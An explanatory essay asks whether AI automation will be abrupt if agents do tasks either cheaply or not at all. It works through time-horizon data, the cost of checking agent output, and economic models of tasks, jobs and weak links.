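# If AI does a task either cheaply or not at all, will automation be abrupt?

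## The claim and what would follow from it

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. It is built around a language model, a system that learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Other software lets the model read files, run code or search the web. Companies now give agents work they used to pay people to do, especially in programming. Whether an agent takes over a task depends on whether it can do the task and how much it costs to run. On one view, ability alone nearly decides this, because an agent that can do a task at all can do it cheaply.

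In *Expenditure on Agents* (April 2026), Tom Cunningham of METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do, wrote that, broadly speaking, agents either do a task more cheaply than people or cannot do it at all. He wrote that there are relatively few tasks that an agent could do, but only at a higher cost than a person. We call this the cheap-or-impossible claim.

Cunningham concluded that "even when agent value is high, agent expenditure might be small"; he did not predict sudden automation. He argued that returns to spending on an agent diminish faster than returns to spending on a person, so a firm gets a lot of cheap work out of agents and then gains little by spending more. A firm that puts 5% of its budget into agents may get far more than 5% of its output from them, so anyone who measures automation by company spending on agents will probably underestimate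 it.

He also compared the cheap-or-impossible claim with two related ones. One is that agents have a lower ceiling than people. The other is that an extra 1% of spending always improves an agent's results by less than it improves a person's, which economists would call a lower elasticity. Cunningham thought the elasticity claim the most useful because researchers can test it at ordinary budgets, whereas the other two depend on what an agent would achieve with an enormous budget. But a lower elasticity is compatible with a long list of tasks that an agent can do at twice a person's price, so the argument for sudden automation needs the cheap-or-impossible claim, which is harder to test.

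### Terms and numbers

A model generation is the step from one leading model to its successor. These steps have become short. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, as Cotra noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

Inference cost is the cost of running a trained model on a task. Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, describes work by Erik Brynjolfsson, Jiaxin Pei and others in which programming agents used a thousand times more tokens than ordinary chat about code. Most of the cost came from the text the agents read rather than the text they wrote.

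The cost ratio is the cost of inference divided by the wage for the same task. Suppose an employer pays a person $100 for a task that takes two hours, and one attempt by an agent costs $3. The cost ratio is then 0.03, which is about what measurements on software tasks have shown.

The cost of using an agent also depends on how often it succeeds. If it succeeds half the time, the employer pays for two attempts on average, and the cost per success is $6. Even at one success in ten, it is only $30. But somebody has to check which attempts succeeded. If checking each attempt takes $20 of a person's time, the cost per success is $23 divided by the success rate, which is $46 at one in two and $230 at one in ten. So an agent with a cost ratio of 0.03 can still cost more than a person if it is unreliable and its work is hard to check. METR (2026), in a July note on ways of measuring agents, says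 more generally that a proper measure of expenditure includes all costs, not just inference.

The time horizon condenses many success rates into one figure. METR paid skilled professionals to do software tasks against the clock, ran each agent several times on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the agent's success rate as the tasks get longer for people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through one half. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the standard curve as

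log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

where p is the agent's probability of success and t is the time a person needs. The number α stands for the agent's ability, and β is the success–duration slope, which tells how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes. Its later GPT-5 reached around 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. By November 2026 Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, could report about a working week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with horizons doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

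The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same gain. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes barely differ in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

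### From cheap-or-impossible to sudden

An argument for sudden automation can start from Cunningham's claim and run as follows.

1. Once an agent can do a task, cost is no barrier to using it.
2. An agent becomes able to do a task when a new model arrives, and not because an old model gets cheaper or somebody gives it a bigger budget.
3. So a task goes from safe for people to uneconomic for people within one model generation.
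4. So workers and governments get little notice.

Cunningham described how tasks are distributed at one moment, but the argument is about how they move over time. Simple arithmetic helps connect the two. Suppose a hundred tasks a year become feasible for agents, and each spends six months in an expensive phase, when an agent can do it but costs more than a person. At any moment, about fifty tasks will be in that phase. If observers find hardly any, then either few tasks are becoming feasible or tasks pass through the phase quickly. Many tasks plainly have become feasible, so finding hardly any in the expensive phase is some evidence that they pass through it quickly. This is evidence only about price, because agents could do a task cheaply from the start and still spend years getting it wrong too often.

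"Sudden" also has more than one meaning here. A single task may suddenly go from impossible for AI to cheap, many tasks may make that change together, or jobs may disappear suddenly. The claim that AI does a task either cheaply or not at all directly concerns only the first of these.

Even if every task goes from impossible for AI to almost free with a single release, a job made up of many tasks can be automated gradually. Suppose an insurance clerk's week consists of twenty two-hour tasks, a new model comes out every four months, and each release automates one task. Agents then free up another two hours, or 5% of the clerk's week, every four months, and they need six years and eight months to get through all twenty tasks.

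If one release automates fifteen of the twenty tasks at once, the clerk may still have a job, because someone has to do the other five. If the insurer can find four times as many claims to process, those five tasks will fill the week. If it can't, it may decide that it needs only a quarter of its clerks, and jobs will then disappear suddenly. The cheap-or-impossible claim is equally true in all of these cases. They differ in how difficulty is distributed across tasks, how tasks fit together into jobs, and how much more of the product customers want.

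METR warns that an 8-hour time horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. It explains that the eight hours are how long a newcomer would need, not someone who knows the project, that the tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. The newest measurements fit that warning. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's figures in November and included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing a new test for AI systems. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual work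 from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for an employee.

### What would count for and against each step

**Cost is no barrier.** This would be supported if, wherever agents succeed, the cost per success, including checking, were nearly always well below a person's pay, and if raising the budget to that level added few new tasks. A large set of tasks that agents complete only at two or five times the human price would count against it. So would a trend described by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which the cost of completing tasks grows faster than the length of the tasks agents can complete. If both triple each year, the ratio of agent cost to human cost stays the same. If cost grows faster, the leading agents become less competitive with people even as they complete longer tasks, and part of the apparent progress comes from heavier spending. In its July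 note, METR expects agents to gain less than people from extra money on most tasks today, but adds that "it could change".

*Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) raises a different sort of objection by treating the automation of most real tasks as a continuum. A firm can let AI do part of a task and leave the rest to a person. If that is the usual pattern, whether an agent can do a task often has no yes-or-no answer, and the share of a task that people do may shrink gradually.

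**Feasibility arrives with a new model.** METR's July note gives some reason to think that new models make tasks feasible, not just cheaper. They seem to have their largest effect at high budgets, where they reach scores that were almost impossible for earlier models at any budget. If progress consisted only of efficiency, each generation would deliver the same results for proportionally less money, and tasks would pass through a stage of being possible but too expensive. To confirm that a new model made a task feasible, researchers would need to give an old model a very generous budget and watch it fail where its successor succeeds. If the old model catches up with more money or better supporting software, the new release was not what made the task feasible.

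**The task flips within one generation.** If the claim is right, the same task should go from near-certain failure to near-certain success between one model and the next. Tasks whose success rate climbs over several generations, from 20% to 50% to 70%, would count against it, at least where checking is expensive. The evidence so far is mixed. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon were all or nothing. Opus 4.6 fits the claim less well. Cotra writes that of 19 software tasks METR estimated would take a person more than 8 hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably, which leaves ten in between.

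The choice of success rate changes the picture a good deal. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 the 50% horizon went from about 4.9 hours to about 12, but the 80% horizon went only from 49 minutes to 70, on figures that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* takes from METR's data. Put back into the logistic curve, those numbers imply that average success on an 8-hour task rose from roughly 41% to 56%. That is a fast improvement for one short generation, and still nothing like a switch from impossible to done. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months and slopes like these, average success at a given task length would need something between nine months and a year to climb from 50% to 80%, which is several generations at the recent pace. (An average can hide sudden flips in individual tasks, of course, and the 12-hour figure is very uncertain: Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.)

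**Workers and governments get little notice.** Sudden flips alone don't imply this, because warning time runs from the first public sign that AI will automate a task to its automation at scale, and a task can flip overnight on a date people expected. Evidence for this step would be agents taking over tasks on which earlier models showed no partial success, forecasters missing the date badly, and firms using the new ability within months. The step would be weaker if scores climb visibly beforehand or firms take years to adopt what already works. Even the judgment tasks in METR's November update gave some advance sign. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now rate "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

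Steady growth in time horizons would give some warning of automation, provided the horizons are roughly right. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that error would move the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by a little over four months, which is tolerable for planning a retraining scheme.

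The difference between test tasks and ordinary work is a much bigger source of error. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google have published for their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. If horizons on real work doubled as fast as those on tests, that gap would mean a delay of about a year and a half between the headline result and the day an agent can do the work. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing much more slowly than the extrapolations, in which case people in those jobs would have even longer.

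## Models of one task and of many tasks

An agent can improve smoothly and still look as though it does each task either cheaply or not at all. Erol, El and colleagues (2025) judge language models by their cost per success in *Cost-of-Pass*. That cost is infinite if the agent never succeeds, and it falls towards the price of a single attempt as the success rate rises. With the $3 attempt and the $100 person of the earlier example, the agent's cost falls to the person's at a success rate of 3%, so the agent can do the task but costs more than a person only while its success rate is below 3%.

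The expensive range runs from a success rate of zero up to the cost ratio. If the cost ratio is 0.03, few tasks will fall into that range. A tester who runs an agent ten times on each task will usually see those few fail every time and record them as impossible. So cheap attempts can produce most of the pattern Cunningham described, even without a jump in ability.

That result assumes that checking which attempts succeeded costs nothing and that a bigger budget doesn't turn failures into successes. If an agent fails at a task with a budget of $3 but succeeds with $300, the task is possible but expensive, so the cheap-or-impossible claim is false for that task.

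### Why a bigger budget may not help

Cunningham's elasticity condition connects how steeply returns diminish with how much a firm will spend. Let E be spending on an agent and V = f(E) the value the firm gets from it. The firm wants V − E to be as large as possible, so it keeps spending until one more dollar brings in exactly one more dollar of value, which is to say f′(E) = 1. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which value rises when spending rises by 1%:

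ε = f′(E) · E / V

At the optimum f′(E) is 1, so ε = E / V. Spending divided by value equals the elasticity.

Suppose the elasticity is 0.1 for agents and 0.5 for people. A firm that spends sensibly then pays $1 for every $10 of value from agents, and $1 for every $2 of value from people. If those elasticities hold at all budgets, doubling the value from people takes four times the money, while doubling the value from agents takes 1,024 times. Nothing on the agent's curve is strictly impossible, but no firm would pay for the upper part of it. A low elasticity can therefore look like a hard limit to anyone with an ordinary budget. (The derivation adds up what agents and people produce separately, so it leaves out people who work with an agent's help.)

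Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer a reason why returns might diminish so steeply. Their subject is agents that look for ways to make algorithms faster, and they compare the possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach every apple, slowly. A robot picks quickly but reaches only the low ones. Let λ be the share of apples within the robot's reach, x_H and x_A the money spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which they find apples. Then

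apples remaining = λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

The term with λ covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the term with 1 − λ covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose the agent can find at most 40% of the improvements. For each $1,000, a person finds about a tenth of the improvements that remain, and the agent works ten times as fast per dollar. With the first $1,000, the agent finds 25% of all the improvements and a person finds about 10%. At roughly $5,000, both have found 40%. At $10,000, the agent is still at 40% and the person has reached 63%.

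The budget at which the agent and a person perform equally well is the agent's expenditure horizon. A sensible firm switches to people well before that, once an extra dollar achieves as much when spent on a person as on the agent. In this example it switches after about $1,800, when the agent has found a third of the improvements. A person would have needed about $4,100 to find as many. Running the agent again adds little because it looks for the same easy improvements, so two agents are not as good as two people even if one agent is as good as one person.

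In a note on the expenditure horizon, METR (2026) tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two regular contributors suggested that each further 1% of speed takes about 16 hours of skilled work, or roughly $2,500. METR then ran six agents, starting from a record set in March 2026. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR remeasured them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains before levelling off. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000.

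This result has the shape the apple-picking model predicts, but it covers only one problem and uses a very rough figure for human work. The $3 attempt is a special case because computer time for experiments made up 70–90% of the cost in most of METR's runs. The work can therefore be expensive even when the agent itself is cheap to run.

The apple-picking model assumes a sharp limit to the agent's reach and works out what follows. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, has a less abrupt limit. In *GATE*, running a model for longer can make up for having trained it with less computing power:

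total capability = training compute × ι^(1/m)

Here ι is the multiple of normal inference that the user pays for, and m is between about 1 and 2. With m = 2, a hundred times the inference has the same effect as ten times the training. *GATE* relies on earlier estimates that a single technique can shift the balance between training and inference by a factor of ten to a hundred at most, and that combining techniques rarely extends this beyond a few orders of magnitude. Past that limit, further gains require a larger training run.

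Using 33 times as much inference on the $3 attempt raises its cost to about $100, the price of the person, and reaches tasks that would otherwise need 5.8 times the training compute. Using a hundred times as much costs $300 and reaches tasks that would otherwise need ten times the training compute. The expensive range therefore covers tasks that need between 5.8 and ten times. A successor trained with 1.7 times as much compute would bring all of them down to the person's price or less, so they would stay in that range for barely a model generation.

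Whether a middle ground exists depends a good deal on how far inference compute can be increased. If it can be increased by a factor of ten thousand, the range runs from 5.8 to 100 times the training compute. The successor would then need seventeen times as much training compute to get past that range, which makes a lasting middle ground much more likely.

### One task, with checking

With the $20 check included, the cost per success is $23/p, where p is the success rate. The agent then breaks even with the $100 person at p = 23%, compared with 3% when checking is free. The cost of checking alone makes the range of success rates at which the agent is more expensive than the person nearly eight times as wide.

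The formula 23/p also assumes that attempts are independent, so that a firm can retry until one works. Often it can't, because some tasks defeat the model every time. METR found that GPT-5 always failed on about a third of tasks near its horizon, so retries on those tasks are wasted. A more cautious firm would make one attempt, check it, and pay a person to do the task if the attempt failed. That costs 23 + 100 × (1 − p) dollars on average.

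| Success rate | Retry until one works, free checking | Retry until one works, $20 per check | One checked attempt, then a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $30 | $230 | $113 |
| 23% | $13 | $100 | $100 |
| 50% | $6 | $46 | $73 |
| 80% | $4 | $29 | $43 |
| 95% | $3 | $24 | $28 |

Both ways of working with a $20 check break even when the agent succeeds 23% of the time. Firms switch to the agent suddenly at that point, but people lose paid work gradually as its success rate rises. For the cautious firm, the $100 cost at break-even consists of $3 for inference, $20 for people to check the agent's work and $77 for people to redo failed work, so people still earn $97. They earn $70 when the agent succeeds half the time and $40 when it succeeds four times in five.

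Erol and colleagues' framework can include the cost of checking answers, but their main results leave it out. One of their own tests shows how much this matters. They told a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer multiple-choice questions at random. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, its cost per correct answer was about $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for the best model that wasn't guessing. Guessing looks nearly forty thousand times cheaper because the calculation doesn't include the cost of finding out which guesses are right.

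A reviewer doesn't have to check everything. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool's commercial value depends on the share of its output that a person still has to inspect, not on its accuracy. If the tool reports a confidence level for each answer, a reviewer can start with the lowest. Without those levels, the reviewer can't sort the answers this way. If sorting lets the reviewer safely skip 70% of the work in our example, checking then costs $6 on average, and the break-even success rate falls from 23% to 9%.

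Average accuracy can also hide the part of a task that most needs checking. One openly available model in *The Checking Problem* scored 93% across all the workflows but 32% on reconciling accounts. It was right about half the time on whether a statement reconciled, and far less often on the size of the discrepancy. A firm that needed the amount would have had to check every reconciliation.

### When errors get through

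A firm can also skip the check and accept the errors. Suppose an uncaught error costs $500. Using the agent unchecked then costs 3 + 500 × (1 − p). Compared with the cautious firm's method, this saves $20 on the check, but each failure costs $500 instead of the $100 for a repair. Skipping the check is cheaper once the agent succeeds more than 95% of the time.

So this task has two thresholds. Below 23%, the firm uses a person alone. Between 23% and 95%, it uses the agent, with a person checking and repairing its work. Above 95%, it uses the agent alone. Paid human work then falls abruptly from $25 to zero, but that $25 is only a quarter of the original work.

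The width of the middle range depends on how much an uncaught error costs. If it costs $2,100, the firm keeps checking until the agent is right 99% of the time. If it costs no more than redoing the work, checking never pays, and the 3% threshold applies again. This is one reason for a point METR makes in its July note on measuring agents, that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. In the $500 example, the first improvement saves $25 per task and the second saves $5.

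Checkers also miss errors. If the checker overlooks one wrong answer in ten, and each missed error costs $500, a failed attempt costs $140 on average instead of $100. The agent then breaks even at a 45% success rate, about twice what it needed with a perfect checker.

Average success on tasks of a given length would take 15 to 20 months to rise from 3% to 23%, and another 28 to 36 months to reach 95%, assuming the slopes implied by the horizons of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and the recent pace of doubling. This estimate extends the fitted curve far from its middle, where it is most reliable, but it suggests that checking can lengthen the expensive phase from almost nothing to more than a year.

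Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, think the cost of checking will hold back automation more and more. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do all the tasks people can.) In their model the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is

c_H = w · t / S

where w is the expert's wage, t is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was right, and S is the expert's experience. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment may take years to reveal itself. Experience shortens the check but raises the wage, so hiring better experts doesn't always make checking cheaper. Catalini and colleagues note that the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds.

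None of this slows automation if firms don't check. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms not to, because a firm that uses unchecked agents keeps the gains while other people bear part of the harm. In the example above, a firm that bears only $200 of the $500 harm stops checking once the success rate reaches 80%, instead of 95%. Expensive checking can therefore make the transition gradual if firms pay for their mistakes, or fast and careless if other people pay for much of the harm.

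A firm may also split the task instead of checking all of it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models computer vision, where better accuracy costs more, and finds that partial automation is often the cheapest choice. The system handles the predictable part of the work and people keep the most uncertain part. When many firms share the cost of one system, more tasks become worth automating and firms automate a larger part of each, which is closer to the claim that AI does a task either cheaply or not at all. Many firms share the cost of language-model agents in this way, so the finding about partial automation probably applies less strongly to them.

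### The rule economists use

Economists have for decades used the rule that a firm automates a task when a machine can do it and costs less than a worker. The break-even calculation is a detailed version of this rule. Zeira (1998) put the rule into a model of economic growth in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*. He considered inventions that save labour but need more capital, and found that only countries with high productivity adopt them. In other countries, wages are too low for the machines to be worth buying.

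The same holds for agents. If the person in our example earned a quarter as much, the task would cost $25 and a check $5, while an attempt would still cost $3. The agent would then have to succeed 32% of the time to break even, up from 23%. If checking were free, the threshold would rise from 3% to 12%. An agent released everywhere on the same day could therefore be worth using in one country and not in another, which would spread the change out over time.

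Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, writes the rule in a form that fits the cheap-or-impossible claim closely. The amount of a given kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q / α

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power applied to the work, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour. If computers cannot do the work at all, α is infinite. Better algorithms can bring α down from infinity to a finite number, and automation makes sense if α times the price of computing power is below the wage.

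In these terms, the cheap-or-impossible claim is that α nearly always drops from infinity straight to a value below that threshold. Restrepo's model does not require this. He separates what is feasible from what is worth doing, and imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world but needs too much computing power to be practical. Some tasks might remain feasible but impractical for a long time.

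In Restrepo's model, the price of computing power depends on what else it could produce. If a release made many tasks feasible at once, firms would bid for the same chips, and an attempt that used to cost $3 might cost more. That would delay automation most for the tasks where the agent's advantage was smallest.

### Many tasks

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, build on Zeira and on work by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. They rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure as the computing power a machine needs to do the task. At any moment, machines can do every task below some threshold of complexity, all equally well, and no task above it at any price. This simplifying assumption is a strict version of the claim that AI does a task either cheaply or not at all. Automation in the model can still be slow or fast, depending on how many tasks lie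 just above the threshold.

Suppose the capability that tasks require follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, so about two-thirds of tasks lie within s of the average. Suppose also that AI automates each task as soon as it reaches the capability the task requires. If each model generation advances by 0.25s, one generation automates at most about 10% of tasks, even near the average, where tasks are most concentrated. If each generation advances by 1s, one generation can automate up to about 38%.

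With the larger steps, the share of tasks AI does rises from 2% to 16%, 50%, 84% and then 98% over four generations. If a new model comes out every four months, that takes a year and four months. With the smaller steps, the same rise takes sixteen generations, or five years and four months, though each individual task is automated just as suddenly.

Automation proceeds differently under other distributions of task complexity. In one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, the threshold grows exponentially and complexity follows a Pareto distribution, in which the number of tasks falls slowly at high levels of complexity. If the share of tasks above complexity I is I^(−a), and I grows at a steady rate g, then the share still left to people after time t shrinks as e^(−agt). AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, with no burst in the middle, and some tasks always remain.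 In other scenarios, complexity has a maximum, which AI reaches after either twenty years or five. Korinek and Suh also consider a large early bout of automation followed by a long tail of harder tasks. An observer early in that bout might easily expect it to continue until no tasks were left.

Nobody has measured the distribution for real work, but the time horizon gives a rough sense of how large the steps are. At the recent pace, the horizon doubles about 1.1 times in a four-month generation. If a typical task takes two hours, that step equals 0.25s when the middle two-thirds of tasks range from about six minutes to more than forty hours, and 1s when they range from about 55 minutes to a little over four hours. One kind of routine report might be that uniform, but office work as a whole varies much more.

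Tasks of the same length don't flip together either. With the slopes from Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, an advance of 1.1 doublings raises average success at a given task length by at most 11 to 15 percentage points, though individual tasks could still flip suddenly. To raise average success by 38 points, a single release would have to lengthen horizons eight- to fifteen-fold. If the slope were steeper, the same advance could raise average success more. One reason to expect a steeper slope in some kinds of work is that errors compound over the steps of a long task.

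The calculation also assumes that one number describes AI's capability at everything. General models make this more plausible, since a single release can improve programming, translation and bookkeeping on the same day. But fields may differ in how close AI is to doing their typical task. Suppose that tasks within each field have spread s, and that the fields' averages are also normally distributed, with a spread of 2s. The combined spread is then √5 · s, or about 2.2s, so a generation that advances by 1s can automate up to 38% of the tasks in a single field but at most about 18% of all tasks.

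Cunningham and Shetty expect a similar smoothing in AI research. In their model, progress comes in jumps because each new generation of AI models puts a new set of improvements within agents' reach. They think overall progress will probably look smooth anyway, because new models arrive quickly, developers keep improving the software around them, and people use AI in their own research between the jumps. Automation that is steady across the economy can still be abrupt for some workers. Each release can automate a steady few per cent of the economy's tasks while automating more than a third of the tasks in one or two occupations.

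## Models of jobs and firms

An AI release may automate a third of an occupation's tasks without eliminating any jobs, or it may automate a single small task and remove the last reason to employ anyone. The outcome depends on how the tasks fit together and on how much it costs a firm to reorganise.

### People fill the gaps

In late 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, debated in an online chat how abruptly AI would change the world. Ngo's general reason to expect few sudden changes was that "humans will be filling in the gaps of whatever AIs can't do". He thought human culture had taken off so sharply because nobody was there to fill the gaps for us, and that we would have developed more gradually if we'd had another intelligent species to learn from.

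Suppose a product takes 100 hours of human work, one hour for each of 100 tasks, and agents do their share for almost nothing. When agents can do 5 of the tasks, the product takes 95 hours of human work, and output per hour of that work rises by 5%. When they can do 15, it is 18% higher than at the start. Even if agents take over each of these tasks overnight, the effect on the firm is small. But the effect of each task is much larger near the end. Going from 50 automated tasks to 51 raises output per hour by 2%, going from 98 to 99 doubles it, and automating the hundredth task eliminates the human work altogether.

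Yudkowsky accepted something like the argument but concluded that AI would have little effect on GDP until it is powerful enough to bypass the human economy entirely. Until then, he thought, people would build industries in which AI does one thing and humans do the rest, take the profit, and automate no further. He also argued that complicated systems usually contain thresholds, and that the story of AI looks smooth to us only because we don't know it yet. If he is right, we can learn little from years of gradual change about how the last tasks will be automated.

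### Weak links

Economists have a quantitative version of this argument. A bottleneck task, or weak link, limits the value of all the other tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much an economy gains if machines become infinitely productive at some of its tasks. Let s be the share of GDP that now pays for those tasks, and let σ be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Output is then multiplied by

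(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, every task is essential, and the gain from automating only some of them is finite however good the machines get. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. Software is about 2% of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. Infinite productivity at all the thinking work people do at computers, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise output by less than a fifth. Infinite productivity at 95% of the economy would raise output to only about 3.6 times its present level.

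The gain from automating that third of GDP depends heavily on σ. It is 50% with σ = 0.5, but with σ = 0.75 output more than triples. Jones and Tonetti defend their low value of σ partly with the history of computing. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% at the end of the 1990s to 3.0%. When something becomes vastly more abundant and its share of income falls, other things are probably limiting output.

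Their account of past automation assumes that machines improve smoothly, which is inconsistent with the cheap-or-impossible claim. Under smooth improvement, a firm switches from a person to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing and the gains come later, as the machine keeps improving. If AI instead does a task cheaply as soon as it can do it at all, the gain on each task would be sudden. A firm that replaces a $100 person with a $3 agent saves $97 on the first day. Weak links would still limit the gain for the whole economy, as they do in the calculations with infinite productivity, which already assume the largest possible jump.

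People can lose their work to AI suddenly even when GDP grows slowly. In the calculation where AI takes over tasks worth a third of GDP, output rises by less than a fifth, while the people who did those tasks lose all of that work. (The calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed. The gain would be larger if the displaced people moved into the remaining work.) Sudden job losses may therefore not show up in GDP.

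Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth in a model where automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. If machines keep improving at the rate typical of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If they improve everywhere as fast as in the computer industry, growth is close to 10% by 2040. It then explodes shortly before 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone. In the slower simulation, an economy that will eventually automate everything and one that will always leave 3% of tasks to people are indistinguishable for 75 years.

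These dates are based on historical rates of automation, and critics dispute that basis. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts Jones's fastest scenario at 13% growth by 2040 but expects at least 30%, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones allows. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, give a different reason to expect a slow finish. In their model, automation depends on data. Its early path can vary widely, but even when AI eventually automates everything, the share of tasks left to people shrinks in the long run only as a power of time. For example, if that share were inversely proportional to time and stood at 10% after twenty years, it would take another twenty years to reach 5% and forty more to reach 2.5%.

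### Chains of steps

Gap-filling works smoothly if people and agents can divide up a job task by task at no extra cost. In practice somebody has to check what an agent hands back. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a firm that can save on checks by letting AI run several neighbouring steps and looking only at the final result. They call such a run a chain. If one check takes c minutes and the AI's success rates on three steps are q₁, q₂ and q₃, the person spends on average

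c / (q₁ · q₂ · q₃)

minutes, because the AI has to get every step right and the person sends it back until it does.

One of their examples has three steps. Suppose an analyst cleans some data, explains the odd values in it and then writes a summary.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the data | 25 min | 25 min | 95% |
| Explain odd values | 6 min | 3.5 min | 30% |
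| Write the summary | 8 min | 4 min | 90% |

If each step is considered separately, only the summary is worth giving to AI. Cleaning takes 25 minutes by hand and 26.3 with AI, because checking is so slow. Explaining takes 6 minutes by hand and 11.7 with AI. The summary takes 8 minutes by hand and 4.4 with AI, so this split takes the analyst 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. If AI runs all three steps and the analyst checks only the summary, the job takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. AI therefore does the explaining even though it fails at that step seven times in ten, because a person doing it would first have to check the cleaning or do it by hand.

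Changing only the AI's success rate on explaining shows how sudden this is. At 11%, the analyst cleans and explains by hand, but at 12% it becomes cheaper to give both steps to AI and check them together. A one-point increase in the success rate on explaining, a six-minute step, therefore also automates cleaning, which takes 25 minutes. At 23%, the analyst also stops checking the work between explaining and summarising.

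However, the analyst's working time barely changes at the 12% threshold, falling from 35.4 minutes to 35.1, because the firm switches at the point where the two arrangements cost the same. The kind of work changes abruptly, from doing to checking, and so does the value of the next improvement in AI. When the success rate reaches 23%, the analyst needs only about 20 minutes.

Demirer and colleagues show the same thing in an example with two steps, where AI quality rises from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the firm doesn't use AI. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, it uses AI for the easier step, and the worker's time falls from 14 minutes to a little over 10. Above 0.92, it chains both steps, and the last bit of improvement cuts the time to 4 minutes. A forecast extrapolated from the middle range would greatly underestimate this final drop.

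The model relies on a quick final check that catches every earlier mistake. In the example, a person has to spend four minutes with the summary and spot data-cleaning errors that would take 25 minutes to find directly. If a proper check of the whole chain took more than nine minutes, the chain would no longer save time over the 35.4-minute arrangement. The model also relies on retries. The three-step chain needs about four attempts on average, and retrying doesn't help if the AI fails on a dataset every time.

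Some evidence suggests that firms already use AI in this way. Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of what AI can do with Anthropic's data on what people use it for, and put each occupation's tasks in the order people do them. AI did runs of neighbouring steps far more often than expected by chance, and it was more likely to do a given step where it also did the steps on either side. The order matters because a step that takes 8 minutes by hand, 6 to check, and succeeds 70% of the time isn't worth giving to AI alone, but two in a row are if they can be checked together in the same 6 minutes. Workflows where such steps were scattered did use less AI. A language model supplied the order of tasks for the occupations, but the results also held for business processes that practitioners had ordered themselves. These findings support the idea that steps move in groups, but they describe AI use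 at one moment, so they don't show how quickly firms reorganise when AI improves.

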